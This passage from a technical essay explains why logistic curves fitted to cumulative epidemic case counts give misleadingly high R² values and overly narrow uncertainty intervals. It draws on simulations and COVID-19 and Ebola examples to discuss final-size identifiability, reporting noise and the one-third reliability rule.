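This makes it unsafe to compare an R² for totals with an R² for new cases. *Temporal patterns and geographic heterogeneity of Zika virus (ZIKV) outbreaks* reports a slightly better fit, by adjusted R², for cumulative data than for new cases in French Polynesia and Colombia. Much or all of such an advantage can arise because R² compares a fit with a flat line, which is easier to beat for totals. Looking at totals is still reasonable, because adding up the counts averages out noise. *A new time-varying coefficient regression approach for analyzing infectious disease data* models cumulative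 counts in Ontario for this reason, but it assesses and compares its models on daily counts because the ultimate goal is to predict those.

Other papers treat R² as a measure of forecast accuracy. *Prediction and analysis of Coronavirus Disease 2019* (2020) calculates it from cumulative cases and states that the closer it is to 1, "the more accurate the prediction". Correlation, a related measure, can stay high despite even larger errors, because it doesn't depend on whether a curve is too high or too low overall. In *Weather-inspired ensemble-based probabilistic prediction of COVID-19* (2020), a logistic curve estimated from the first 25 days of Chinese data had a 99.8% correlation with the reported totals, but its root mean squared error was 1,603 cases, slightly more than an average day's new cases in that period.

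For Senegal's data, R² would fall to the fitVirus threshold of 0.8 only if the curve's typical error reached about 540 cases, or four weeks of cases at the average rate. Batista also requires a p-value below 0.05. Senegal's p-value has 230 zeros after the decimal point, but the test compares the logistic curve with a model that predicts a total of zero on every day. The test also assumes independent errors, and *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* explains that running totals violate this assumption. A later release of fitVirus reports R² separately for total cases and for the daily rate, which is more informative.

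R² also barely distinguishes the right S-shaped curve from the wrong ones. Spiess and Neumeyer (2010), in *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*, tested this with simulated data. They used an S-shaped curve called the log-logistic as the true curve, calculated 26 points on it and added random noise. They repeated this 2,000 times at each of six noise levels and fitted nine different S-shaped curves to every data set.

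At the lowest noise level, the true curve had an average adjusted R² (R² with a small penalty for extra parameters) of 0.999995. The ordinary three-parameter logistic curve, which was the wrong model, scored 0.9996, even though its residual variance, which measures the average squared error, was 74 times as large as the true curve's. At the highest noise level, all nine curves scored between 0.990 and 0.992.

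Spiess and Neumeyer also measured how often each criterion selected the true curve. At the second-lowest noise level, adjusted R² selected it in 43% of the simulations. The Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters more heavily, selected it in 82%. They recommend against using R² alone to validate nonlinear models. They add that the usual reading of R², as the share of variation that the model explains, strictly holds only for linear regression, because in nonlinear models the explained and unexplained variation need not add up to the total.

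Their data came from laboratory measurements rather than epidemics, and their noise was independent from point to point. But a curve with the wrong shape can also have an R² above 0.99 when fitted to epidemic totals, so a value of 0.995 is weak evidence that the logistic curve is the right one.

### How much of the daily error is unavoidable?

Some daily error would remain even if the forecaster knew the true average number of new cases. If cases arrive independently at a steady rate, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. With a mean of 15 cases a day, which is close to Senegal's average from 14 to 25 September, the standard deviation is 3.9 cases, or 26% of the mean. With a mean of 1,000 cases a day, it would be 3% of the mean.

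Real counts usually vary more than this, which statisticians call overdispersion. Infections come in clusters, such as a household or a party, and laboratories report results in batches. Roukema (2020), in *Anti-clustering in the national SARS-CoV-2 daily infection counts*, compared each day's count with the median of the four neighbouring days. Of 78 countries, 63 had counts that were inconsistent with Poisson noise, almost always because they varied too much. (Algeria's varied suspiciously little.)

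Roukema describes the extra noise with a cluster size, φ. If infections arrive in groups of φ, the relative noise in a daily count of n grows from 1/√n to √(φ/n). New Zealand, one of the ten least noisy countries, had a cluster size of 4.3. The same cluster size in Senegal would raise the noise at 15 cases a day from 26% to 54%. The 54% includes some of the weekly reporting cycle, because Roukema's method treats regular weekday dips as noise.

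The negative binomial distribution is the more common way to allow for overdispersion. Its variance has an extra term proportional to the square of the mean. *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* (2025) uses this distribution to account for measurement error, behaviour and chance. *Fractional Order or False Memory* (2026) uses a variance of μ + μ²/10 in its simulations, where μ is the mean. At 15 cases a day, the standard deviation is then 41% of the mean. The table compares the three assumptions.

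| True mean per day | Poisson | Clusters of 4.3 | Negative binomial, μ + μ²/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 26% | 54% | 41% |
| 100 | 10% | 21% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 7% | 32% |

With the negative binomial, the noise never falls below about 32%, however many cases there are. Daily counts may therefore be unpredictable even in a large outbreak. They are more predictable if the extra variation comes from many small clusters, which average out, than if it comes from something that affects the whole day's count, such as a closed laboratory.

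Weekday effects add to the error, but a forecaster can remove some of them. In *Country-report pattern corrections of new cases*, Villanueva, Conesa and colleagues (2024) divided each day's count by the average of the surrounding week. Across Europe in autumn 2020, reports on Mondays and Tuesdays were roughly 20% below that average. If the average was 15 reports a day, about 12 would be expected on a Monday, so a curve that correctly predicted the average would be 25% too high that day, even before random noise. Villanueva and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each count by the usual ratio for its weekday.

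Correcting for the weekly reporting cycle works only while the pattern stays the same. In the US states that Nash and colleagues studied, reports were lowest on Tuesdays early in the pandemic and on Saturdays during the Omicron wave. A seven-day average removes the cycle without requiring a fixed pattern, but Gallagher and colleagues note that it makes new trends appear later.

Random noise causes larger percentage errors when counts are small. If the true mean is 15, the forecast is exactly 15 and the only noise is Poisson, the reported count will still be 10 or lower on about one day in eight, making the forecast at least 50% too high. The error can't exceed 100% of the reported count when the forecast is too low, but it has no upper limit when the forecast is too high. On a day with no reported cases, the percentage error is undefined. Diouf and Ndiaye ran into this problem elsewhere in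 their paper, when they divided each day's new cases by the previous day's. The average of these ratios came out as infinity, as happens when a day with cases follows a day without any. Villanueva and colleagues left out countries with fewer than 100 cases a day, partly because a single local outbreak can determine the trend when counts are that small.

Senegal's counts from 14 to 19 September can be split roughly into noise and curve error. They averaged 17 a day, with a variance 3.4 times what a Poisson distribution would give. That ratio is similar to New Zealand's cluster size, though six days are too few to measure it precisely. The lowest count, 5 cases, fell on a Monday according to the table's dates, so weekend reporting may have contributed to it.

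A forecaster who knew the average in advance and predicted 17 cases every day would have missed by about 6 cases a day, whereas the curve missed by an average of 17. On 14 September, a prediction of 17 would still have been more than 200% too high, so a large part of the curve's 600% error that day came from an unusually low count. The other days are better evidence about the curve, which was still too high by 52% and 27% on 16 and 18 September, even though reports on those days were above average.

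Adding up the days makes it easier to tell a constant overestimate from random error, because random highs and lows partly cancel. For a six-day sum of about 100 cases, Poisson noise is 10%, and clusters of 4.3 cases would raise it to about 20%. The curve's six-day sum was 99% too high, about five times the larger figure.

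## What goes wrong when the curve is fitted to running totals?

Fitting the curve to running totals makes the results look far more certain than they are. The estimates often change little, but their standard errors and intervals are much too small because the usual formulas treat each total as new evidence, though most of it is carried over from the day before.

### How errors build up in the total

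Ma points out that least squares does not use the order of the observations. A program such as fitVirus also calculates its standard errors as if the errors had constant variance and were independent, meaning that today's error would not help to predict tomorrow's.

Adding up the counts breaks both assumptions. If an office reports 50 cases on a day that had 40, the daily series contains one error of 10 cases. The running total is 10 too high on that day and on every later day until somebody corrects it. If the daily errors are e1, e2, e3 and so on, the error in the total on day t is

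e1 + e2 + … + et

The error in the running total on day t is the sum of the daily errors up to that day. If the daily errors are independent and each has variance σ², this sum has variance tσ², so its standard deviation is ten times as large on day 100 as on day 1. Neighbouring totals also share nearly all their daily errors. The correlation between the errors in the totals on an earlier day s and a later day t is √(s/t), which is 0.995 for days 99 and 100. *Nowcasting COVID-19 incidence indicators during the Italian first outbreak* (Alaimo Di Loro, Divino and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler reason to reject independent errors in the totals. A running total of cases cannot fall, but independent errors would sometimes push it below the previous day's total.

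Suppose an outbreak averages 20 new cases a day, with independent daily noise that has a standard deviation of 5. After 100 days, a forecaster who averages the daily counts gets a standard error of 0.5 cases a day, which matches the estimate's typical error. A second forecaster uses least squares to fit a straight line through zero to the running totals. The slope is nearly as good an estimate, with a typical error of 0.55, but the usual formula gives it a standard error of less than 0.03. That is about 20 times too small, and a 95% interval based on it would contain the true average less than one time in ten. The standard error is too small by a factor of about twice the square root of the number of days, so the problem gets worse with more data.

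### The Ebola simulations

In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (2015), King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues tested fitting to running totals on simulated Ebola outbreaks. They used an SEIR model in which chance affects who becomes infected and when. The basic reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible, was 1.4. Each outbreak began with 10 infected people in a population the size of Guinea's, and the authorities reported one case in five.

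They simulated 500 outbreaks of 39 weeks at each of three levels of reporting noise, set by a parameter k. The variance of a weekly count was its mean plus k times the square of the mean. At k = 0 the noise was Poisson. At k = 0.2 and 0.5, the standard deviation of a large count was about 45% and 71% of its mean. They then fitted a deterministic version of the same model to the weekly counts and to the running totals.

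The estimates of the reproduction number varied considerably but had little bias with either kind of data. Early in an outbreak, both series grow exponentially at the same rate, so either can be used to estimate the number. The fits to weekly counts recovered the true reporting noise, but the fits to totals greatly underestimated it. With totals, the 99% intervals for the reproduction number were much narrower and contained the true value only about 25% of the time. King and colleagues repeated the test with ordinary least squares, the method fitVirus uses, and the intervals again missed the true value far too often.

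They also fitted the models to real weekly reports from West Africa up to 1 October 2014. The table gives the results for the deterministic model, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Reproduction number, weekly counts | Reproduction number, running totals | Noise k, weekly counts | Noise k, running totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 1.2 (1.2–1.3) | 1.2 (1.2–1.24) | 0.37 | 0.024 |
| Liberia | 1.9 (1.7–2.2) | 2.0 (1.9–2.1) | 0.23 | 0.02 |
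| Sierra Leone | 1.3 (1.3–1.4) | 1.3 (1.25–1.31) | 0.04 | 0.0011 |

Fitting the model to running totals instead of weekly counts barely changes the estimated reproduction numbers, but it makes the estimated noise 11 to 36 times smaller. For Liberia, the width of the interval around the reproduction number shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2. The stochastic and deterministic versions of the model gave almost the same intervals when both used weekly counts, so the choice of data mattered more for these estimates than the type of model.

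The type of model also affects forecasts. King and colleagues compared two forecasts for Sierra Leone. A deterministic model fitted to running totals gave a narrow uncertainty band that did not widen enough further into the future. A model that included chance, fitted to weekly counts, gave a much wider band that kept expanding. The two forecasts differ in both data and model, but King and colleagues attribute the insufficient widening to the deterministic model. A few extra infections this week lead to more next week, and a deterministic model leaves out this "process noise".

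They advise fitting models to raw counts whenever possible and "never to temporally accumulated data". They also advise against using deterministic models for forecasting. A logistic curve is deterministic, so fitting one to daily counts follows only part of their advice.

Published Ebola models show a similar pattern. Chretien, Riley and George (2015), in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, collected 16 estimates of the reproduction number with 95% intervals. The median interval was about 85% narrower for the 11 models fitted to running totals than for the five fitted to counts from separate periods, mostly weeks. The models also differed in other ways, so fitting to running totals may not explain the whole difference.

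### Does this apply to a logistic curve?

The 25% figure comes from a transmission model and may not hold for a logistic curve. The underlying argument still applies, because the error in a running total is the sum of the daily errors whichever curve is fitted. The standard error of 129 cases for Senegal's final size is therefore probably too small, since it came from a fit to running totals.

Lambert, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Autocorrelated measurement processes and inference for ordinary differential equation models*, tested correlated errors on a logistic curve directly. In their simulations, each error consisted of a fraction ρ of the previous error plus new random noise. For the simple case of estimating a constant average, they show that wrongly assuming independence makes the variance of the estimate too small by a factor of

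(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

At ρ = 0.8 the factor is 9, so the standard error is three times too small. At ρ = 0.975 the factor is 79, and the standard error is almost nine times too small. The formula also worked fairly well for the logistic curve until the correlation became very high.

The simulation used ten data sets at each of five values of ρ between 0.8 and 0.975, with 2,000 observations in each data set. Fits that assumed independent errors gave 95% intervals for the growth rate that contained the true value in at most 60% of the data sets at any level of ρ. Fits that modelled the correlation reached 100% at the best level. Modelling the correlation also made the growth rate estimates somewhat more accurate on average, but the ceiling estimates were about as accurate either way. Ten data sets per level are too few for precise percentages, but the difference is large.

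Old errors gradually fade in these simulations, but in a running total they stay at full strength. This corresponds to ρ = 1, where the factor becomes infinite.

### Fitting the daily increments

At ρ = 1, the new part of each day's error is that error minus the previous day's. For running totals, this difference is the reported daily count minus the curve's daily count, so modelling the correlation between totals correctly means fitting the daily counts. Alaimo Di Loro and colleagues reach the same result through probabilities. If daily counts are independent around the curve, the probability of the whole series of totals is the product of the probabilities of the daily counts. Working with the daily counts therefore loses no information.

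The forecaster keeps the logistic curve C(t) for the total but calculates its daily increments:

C(t) − C(t − 1)

The program compares these increments with the reported daily counts.

The forecaster then chooses a probability distribution for the reported counts. With a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the expected count. In the earlier worked example, a miss of 20 cases therefore weighs about four times as much on day 20, when the curve implies 62 new cases, as on day 46, when it implies 250. The program looks for the K, r and A that make the reported counts most probable. It does this by maximizing the log-likelihood, which apart from a constant is the sum over all days of

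reported count × ln(increment) − increment

If the counts are overdispersed, the negative binomial distribution is a better choice. It adds one parameter, which sets the extra variance. *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* fits a logistic curve to daily increments with this distribution, because fits to cumulative counts can be overconfident.

The parametric bootstrap then provides the intervals. The program draws an artificial count for each day from the fitted distribution, for example from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 62 for day 20. It refits the curve to the artificial series and records the new K, r and A. After several hundred repetitions, the range of the middle 95% of the K values is the 95% interval for the final size, and the peak dates give an interval in the same way.

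Each refitted curve gives only an expected count for a future day, so a forecast interval for reported cases also requires drawing a random count around that expected count, as Alaimo Di Loro and colleagues do. To forecast the total, the forecaster can add the simulated future counts to the last reported total, which removes the jump-off error.

The bootstrap includes only the kinds of error that the program simulates. If every artificial series comes from a logistic curve with independent noise, the interval does not account for the possibility that the epidemic follows a different curve.

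### What current software does

Recent toolboxes fit growth curves to new cases. *GrowthPredict* (Chowell, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2024) describes a MATLAB toolbox that offers least squares fitting, Poisson noise and three forms of negative binomial noise. Its parametric bootstrap uses 300 repetitions in the tutorial, which leaves only seven or eight values beyond each end of a 95% interval, so the end points are slightly imprecise.

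The options still matter. The tutorial's own example, on mpox in the United States, uses least squares with normal errors. *Retrospective evaluation of short-term forecast performance of ensemble sub-epidemic frameworks* gives the variance for this kind of bootstrap as the sum of squared residuals divided by the number of observations minus the number of parameters. This single variance applies to the whole outbreak, so the artificial counts are as noisy in a week with few cases as at the peak.

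In the written instructions for GrowthPredict, the 95% prediction interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the refitted curves. *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting* (Karami, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same calculation for a related toolbox, QuantDiffForecast. Followed literally, both descriptions give an interval for the expected count, which is too narrow for the reported count.

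GrowthPredict also compares the counts with the curve's rate, dC/dt, instead of its increments. *Comparing Bayesian and frequentist inference in biological models* (Mohammed, Karami and Chowell, 2025) does the same with weekly data. An increment is close to the rate in the middle of its interval, so if the data file dates each count to the end of the interval, the fitted peak comes about half an interval late. The delay is about half a day for daily counts and three and a half days for weekly ones.

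Fitting the curve to new cases instead of running totals still gives an estimate of the epidemic's final size. *A MATLAB toolbox to fit and forecast growth trajectories* fitted a generalized logistic curve, which allows slower early growth, to weekly US mpox cases from May to December 2022 and estimated a final size of about 28,000 to 31,000 cases.

Daily counts also make problems easier to see. Alaimo Di Loro and colleagues fitted the increments of a Richards curve to Italy's daily cases with negative binomial noise. On the days used in the fit, R² was 0.941 and the 95% intervals contained 94.5% of the counts. Residuals seven days apart were correlated because the curve was too high on Mondays and Tuesdays. Adding a term for those two days weakened the correlation and raised R² to 0.956.

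### Why daily increments are not enough

Ma fitted the increments of a logistic curve with a Poisson distribution, as recommended, but the intervals were still too narrow. In 400 simulated SEIR epidemics, the 95% intervals for the initial growth rate contained the true value only 43% of the time. With a Richards curve, which has one more parameter, they contained it 65% of the time.

Ma attributes the shortfall to process noise. The simulated epidemics differed because chance affected who became infected, but the fit treated all the variation as independent reporting error. The logistic curve's shape may also have contributed, since an SEIR epidemic does not follow it exactly and the more flexible curve did better. Ma expects the intervals to improve when the authorities detect only a small share of cases, because reporting error then makes up more of the total noise.

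In *Stochasticity and the limits to confidence when estimating R_0 of Ebola*, Taylor, Dushoff and Weitz (2016) included process noise by simulating whole epidemics with a transmission model, then measured the growth of each simulated outbreak. The true growth time, over which cases multiply by about 2.7, was 20 days. The middle 95% of the estimates ranged from 16.6 to 28.5 days with new cases and from 17.0 to 30.1 days with running totals.

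This is the best evidence in favour of totals. The two ranges are almost equally wide because Taylor and colleagues based the uncertainty on the spread between epidemics, not on how closely each curve fitted. The standard errors of the individual fits were again smaller for totals. However, the simulations contained no reporting error, so they do not show that totals work equally well when daily reports are noisy.

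### When totals help, and what weekly counts can do

Running totals are also less affected by misdated reports. If an office reports one case a day late, the daily series has one case too few on the first day and one too many on the next, while the running total is wrong only on the first day. If all errors were independent delays like this, the totals would meet the usual assumption of independent errors. The daily counts would not, because errors on neighbouring days would have a correlation of −0.5. Real data also contain lasting errors and random variation in the number of infections, both of which build up in the total.

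Sometimes forecasters have only totals. *Forecasting and Uncertainty in Modeling the 2014-2015 Ebola Epidemic in West Africa* (2015) used them because the authorities published no daily counts, and because reclassified cases would have made some differences between successive totals negative. Since the usual uncertainty intervals could be too narrow, the paper instead explored a wide range of parameter values. Revisions also affected the figures for an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* does not automatically treat the difference between two reports as new cases.

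Irregular reporting is a smaller problem. In 2014, the World Health Organization updated its Ebola figures every two to nine days. *Temporal Variations in the Effective Reproduction Number* divides the new cases between two updates by the number of days. A forecaster can also subtract the logistic curve's total at one update from its total at the next and compare the result with the difference between the reported totals.

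Weekly counts provide much of the smoothing of running totals without the accumulated errors. A report that is a day late usually stays in the same week, and the weekday cycle disappears. If the daily errors are independent, so are the errors of separate weeks. However, the latest days can't be used until their week is complete. The curve is also fitted to fewer points, 26 instead of 184 for a series as long as Senegal's, but this loses little information if the expected count changes slowly within a week.

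A seven-day moving average is not a substitute for the daily counts, because neighbouring averages share six of their seven days. Even if the daily errors are independent, the errors in neighbouring averages have a correlation of 6/7, or 0.86. If the underlying average is constant, treating the smoothed values as independent makes its standard error about 2.6 times too small.

Whichever counts they use, forecasters can check the fit by calculating the correlation between successive residuals. Lambert and colleagues recommend this check, and advise asking whether any correlation comes from the measurements or the model. For example, a logistic curve fitted to an outbreak that follows a Gompertz curve leaves long runs of residuals with the same sign. Senegal's six overestimates in a row are a short run of this kind. A different error distribution could have widened the intervals, but it would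 not have changed the logistic curve's symmetry.

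## How early can the final size and peak date be trusted?

Even if an epidemic follows one logistic curve, forecasters can't estimate its final size with any confidence until daily counts are near or past their peak, though they can estimate its growth rate much earlier. Estimates of the peak date are more stable than estimates of the final size, but fits made before the peak tend to place it close to the last day of data.

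### Why early totals barely depend on K

Turning the logistic formula upside down splits it into a term without K and a term with K:

1/C = exp(−rt)/C0 + (1 − exp(−rt))/K

Early in an outbreak, the first term is much the larger of the two, and it contains only the starting total and the growth rate. If r and C0 stay fixed, a small percentage change in K changes the total C by that percentage multiplied by

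(C/K)(1 − exp(−rt))

Once the outbreak has grown well beyond its starting total, the second factor is close to 1, so the multiplier is roughly C/K, the share of the final cases that have already occurred. A 10% increase in K therefore raises the present total by about 1% when a tenth of the cases have occurred, and by about 5% at the halfway point. The table gives the exact figures for the earlier worked example, with K = 10,000, r = 0.1 and 100 starting cases. The last column gives the error in K that results from a 1% error in the total.

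| Share of final cases so far | Rise in total if K is 10% higher | Error in K from a 1% error in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% | 11% |
| 25% | 2.3% | 4% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 2% |
| 75% | 7.3% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 8.9% | 1.1% |

A real fit also has to estimate r, which makes K harder to find, because a slightly lower growth rate can offset the effect of a much larger K on the early data. Suppose a second curve also starts at 100 cases but has a final size of 20,000 instead of 10,000 and a growth rate of 0.0984 instead of 0.1. Both curves reach about 695 cumulative cases on day 20, and they differ by less than 3 cases until then. Poisson noise in the number of new cases on day 20 alone has a standard deviation of 8. Yet the second outbreak ends up twice as large and peaks eight days later.

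The final size, K, is structurally identifiable, which means that perfect data would determine it. Three exact totals are enough to calculate it. Early in an outbreak, however, K is not practically identifiable, because it can't be estimated precisely from the available data. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) cites a calculation showing that the early part of an S-shaped growth curve depends on the growth rate and hardly at all on K, and that this reverses after the point of steepest growth.

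Even the structural result depends on the logistic shape. Sandberg and colleagues describe an S-shaped curve that grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling, then slows. Before that point, a forecaster with infinitely many perfect observations could not tell a ceiling of 1 from a ceiling of 5. A forecaster can extrapolate a logistic curve from its first slight slowing only because the model assumes that growth per case falls linearly as cumulative cases rise. Sandberg and colleagues warn that choosing such a model when the data contain no information about the ceiling gives "spurious certainty".

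### Batista's daily estimates for China and South Korea

The table below gives a selection of Batista's daily refits, which show the estimates a forecaster would have had at each stage. The fourth column is the estimated final size divided by the total reported so far.

| Last day of data (2020) | Reported total | Estimated K | K divided by total | Estimated peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 31 January | 11,789 | 17,884 | 1.5 | 30 January |
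| China, 5 February | 28,028 | 44,255 | 1.6 | 4 February |
| China, 11 February | 44,438 | 50,724 | 1.1 | 5 February |
| China, 12 February | 59,800 | 70,500 | 1.2 | 8 February |
| China, 14 February | 66,492 | 99,501 | 1.5 | 11 February |
| China, 2 March | 80,151 | 80,741 | 1.0 | 9 February |
| South Korea, 24 February | 833 | 1,105 | 1.3 | 23 February |
| South Korea, 27 February | 1,766 | 3,355 | 1.9 | 27 February |
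| South Korea, 28 February | 2,337 | 7,021 | 3.0 | 1 March |
| South Korea, 29 February | 3,150 | 17,145 | 5.4 | 5 March |
| South Korea, 1 March | 3,736 | 8,639 | 2.3 | 2 March |
| South Korea, 2 March | 4,335 | 7,214 | 1.7 | 1 March |

The first estimate of China's final size was 17,884 cases, and the reported total passed it within three days. From 31 January to 5 February, the reported total more than doubled, while the estimated final size, K, stayed between 1.5 and 1.6 times the latest total. The estimate was therefore little more than a fixed multiple of the cases already reported.

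From 6 February the estimates of K seemed to converge. They rose by only about 11% over the next five days, from 45,828 to 50,724, and the Shanks transformation of the last three values gives a limit of about 51,100. On 12 February the case total rose by 15,362, compared with 1,800 the day before, because Hubei province had begun to count patients diagnosed from symptoms and chest scans without a positive laboratory test. Many of these people had been ill for some time, but they all entered the fit as one day's growth. K reached 99,501 two days later and then fell in each of the next 17 daily fits. Nobody can tell from the national totals whether 51,100 would have been about right under the old definition.

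South Korea's estimates were even less stable. K rose from 1,105 to 17,145 in five days, then fell to 7,214 two days later. Much of the fall came from a single observation. The estimate halved when the country reported 586 new cases on 1 March, after 813 the day before. By 11 March the reported total was 7,869, already above the 2 March estimate. Batista warned that forecasts at such an early stage were "very questionable".

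His daily tables have no standard errors, but his main fit for South Korea gives K as 7,884 with a standard error of 100. The country had more than 10,000 cases by early April, over 20 standard errors above that estimate. Italy had passed 100,000 cases by the end of March, more than 17 standard errors above the fitVirus estimate of 29,124 from 11 March. Misses this large mean that the outbreaks did not stay on one logistic curve, or that the errors were not independent.

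### What simulated outbreaks show

Simulations remove doubt about the curve's shape, because the researcher chooses the true curve. In the early 1990s, Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis fitted logistic curves to artificial S-curves with different amounts of noise and different lengths of history. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) describes some 35,000 of these fits. The study's rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the final size, K, will be less than 20% with 90% confidence. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives the same rule with 95% confidence and reports 40,000 fits. The 90% figure is safer to use because it comes from the study's own summary.

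The uncertainty grows quickly when less of the curve has been observed. *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19* (Debecker and Modis, 2020) reproduces a plot from the original study that shows fits to the first 20% of a curve. In these fits, a growth rate 10% lower could correspond to a final size up to twice as large. This is the same trade-off as in the two curves above, but with enough noise to allow a larger change in r.

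Debecker and Modis treat the trade-off as a fact about epidemics. They conclude that some ways of flattening the curve probably increased the number of people infected, because flatter curves went with more cases in 25 heavily affected countries. The simulation does not support this conclusion. Its correlation is between errors in two estimates made from the same incomplete data, and would appear whether or not slower epidemics were larger. The comparison between countries is also weak evidence, because a government facing a large outbreak has more reason to impose long restrictions.

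Other simulations are less encouraging than the rule of thumb. Cook, in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, generated 16 random points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The fitting program failed to converge when the data covered only the early part of the curve, and also when they extended to the midpoint. When the data extended to 88% of the ceiling, the program converged, but its estimates of the ceiling ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. At 95%, they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18. Adding more data points narrowed the range when the program converged, but did not make it converge on early data.

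The difference comes at least partly from the assumed noise. Debecker and Modis's rule allows an error of 10% of each point, so in an outbreak of 10,000 cases, a total of 100 would be accurate to within 10. Cook's noise has the same size everywhere, which would be 500 cases in that outbreak even when the total is only 100, so early data are almost useless. Cook also gives the full range of the estimates, which is wider than a 90% range. Errors in a running total accumulate from day to day, and neither kind of noise matches this, so the rule's 20% is not a safe margin for an epidemic.

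Sandberg and colleagues used the same curve and noise as Cook, but only five observations, all from before the midpoint. The true values at the first three observations were between 0.7% and 4.7% of the ceiling, which is smaller than the noise. The researchers estimated the ceiling by Bayesian updating, which starts with a prior probability for each possible value and revises it using the data. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known.

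These averages make the estimates look more accurate than they are. The prior gave equal probability to every ceiling between 0 and 2, so an analysis with no data would have returned 1, the true value. Knowing the growth rate brought the average closer to the truth, but the standard deviation of the estimates between repetitions was 0.19 instead of 0.14. Sandberg and colleagues add that the uncertainty in any single repetition is far larger than the averages suggest.

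Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, followed the estimates through a whole outbreak. They used the generalized logistic curve

dC/dt = rC^p(1 − C/K)

in which an exponent p slightly below 1 slows the early growth. The true final size was 20,000 and the outbreak started with 6 cases, which with their other parameters puts the peak at about the 57th observation. They fitted the curve's increments to the first 20 observations, then to the first 30, and so on up to 90. At each of three noise levels they generated 500 data sets and calculated a 95% interval for every fit with a parametric bootstrap.

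Of the three parameters, K was the hardest to estimate. After 20 observations, when the outbreak had produced only about 120 cases, the interval for K with Poisson noise ran from 12,766 to 991,896. With either of the two higher noise levels, the interval started above 73,000, so it excluded the true value. The upper ends are artificial because the program could not search above 1,000,000. After 90 observations, both ends of all three intervals rounded to 20,000 cases.

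Karami and colleagues compare parameters by taking the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of each interval's upper end to its lower end, so a value of 1 means the upper end is ten times the lower. The value for K fell below 1 only after about 50 to 60 observations, around the peak, whereas r and p were already tightly constrained before the peak. Falling below 1 is a lenient standard, since an interval from 7,000 to 60,000 would meet it.

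With the noisier data, the uncertainty in K could even grow as the outbreak began to slow, and it dropped sharply only when the fit included observations from after the peak. Narrow intervals could also be unreliable. Across all the growth and transmission models in the study, 104 combinations of model, parameter and noise ended with narrow intervals, but in 27 of them the intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time.

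### The one-third rule

In March 2020, Tátrai and Várallyay proposed treating a forecast as reliable if the estimated final size is less than three times the latest cumulative case count, meaning that more than a third of the predicted cases have already occurred (*COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting*).

They based the rule on Chinese provinces whose outbreaks had ended. For each province, they fitted the first 10 days, then the first 11, and so on, and compared each estimate with the known final total. Early estimates were usually 10 to 50 times too high and then converged over 10 to 20 days. After this early phase, a ratio between 2 and 3 corresponded to an overestimate of at most a factor of two, a ratio of 2 to an overestimate of 30 to 70%, and a ratio below 2 to a "moderate error". Ratios far above 3 corresponded to overestimates of 5 to 30 times or more.

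The rule has some basis, because when a third of the cases really have occurred, a 1% error in the cumulative count causes an error of only about 3% in K if r and C0 are known. But the rule relies on the estimated K rather than the true final size. An estimate that is much too low makes the ratio of K to cumulative cases small, so the worst underestimates pass most easily.

In Batista's estimates for South Korea, the ratio was 1.3 on 24 February, so the estimated final size of 1,105 would have passed the rule, although it was about a seventh of the total reported by 11 March. On 28 February the ratio was just over 3, so the estimate of 7,021 would have failed, although it was much closer to that total. China's ratio was 1.5 on 31 January, when the estimated final size was less than a quarter of the total reported by 2 March. Italy's ratio was 2.3 on 11 March.

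This test differs slightly from the way the rule's inventors, Tátrai and Várallyay, applied it. They fitted a log-logistic curve, in which the number of cases depends on a power of time, instead of the standard logistic curve. Their curve approaches its ceiling more slowly, which may help to explain why their early estimates were too high and Batista's too low. But their own forecasts, made with data up to 27 March 2020, do little better.

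| Country | Ratio | Forecast final size | Later reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | 2.2 | 1,400 | 1,468 by 24 May 2020 |
| United States | 2.7 | 272,177 | over 1 million by the end of April 2020 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.9 | 4,256 | 49,176 by 15 May 2020 |
| Senegal | 6.1 | 723 | at least 3,625 by 19 September 2020 |

The forecasts for Slovenia and the United States both passed the test. Slovenia's was good, at least for the first wave, but the one for the United States was less than a third of the total a month later. The rule correctly marked the forecasts for Saudi Arabia and Senegal as unreliable, but it also marked them as probably far too high, when they were in fact far too low.

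The evidence from China was narrow because it came from small outbreaks that strict controls had ended within weeks. Tátrai and Várallyay give no results for Hubei. They also left out places whose totals no longer followed the curve, such as South Korea, so the rule's success partly reflects which outbreaks they chose. Even among the Chinese regions in their table, the fitted final size for Shanghai was 376 when the city had already reported about 470 cases. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the rule could be trusted only if the forecaster knows the ceiling from independent evidence.

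### When the peak date becomes reliable

The peak date depends on the same ratio as the one-third rule. On a logistic curve, the number of days until the peak is

ln(K/C − 1)/r

If the forecast final size is twice the cumulative cases to date, the fitted curve peaks today. If the ratio is smaller, the peak has already passed. If the ratio is 3, the peak is ln(2)/r days away, which is the time that cases take to double early in the outbreak. A forecast therefore passes the one-third rule when the fitted curve is less than one early doubling time from its peak, or past it.

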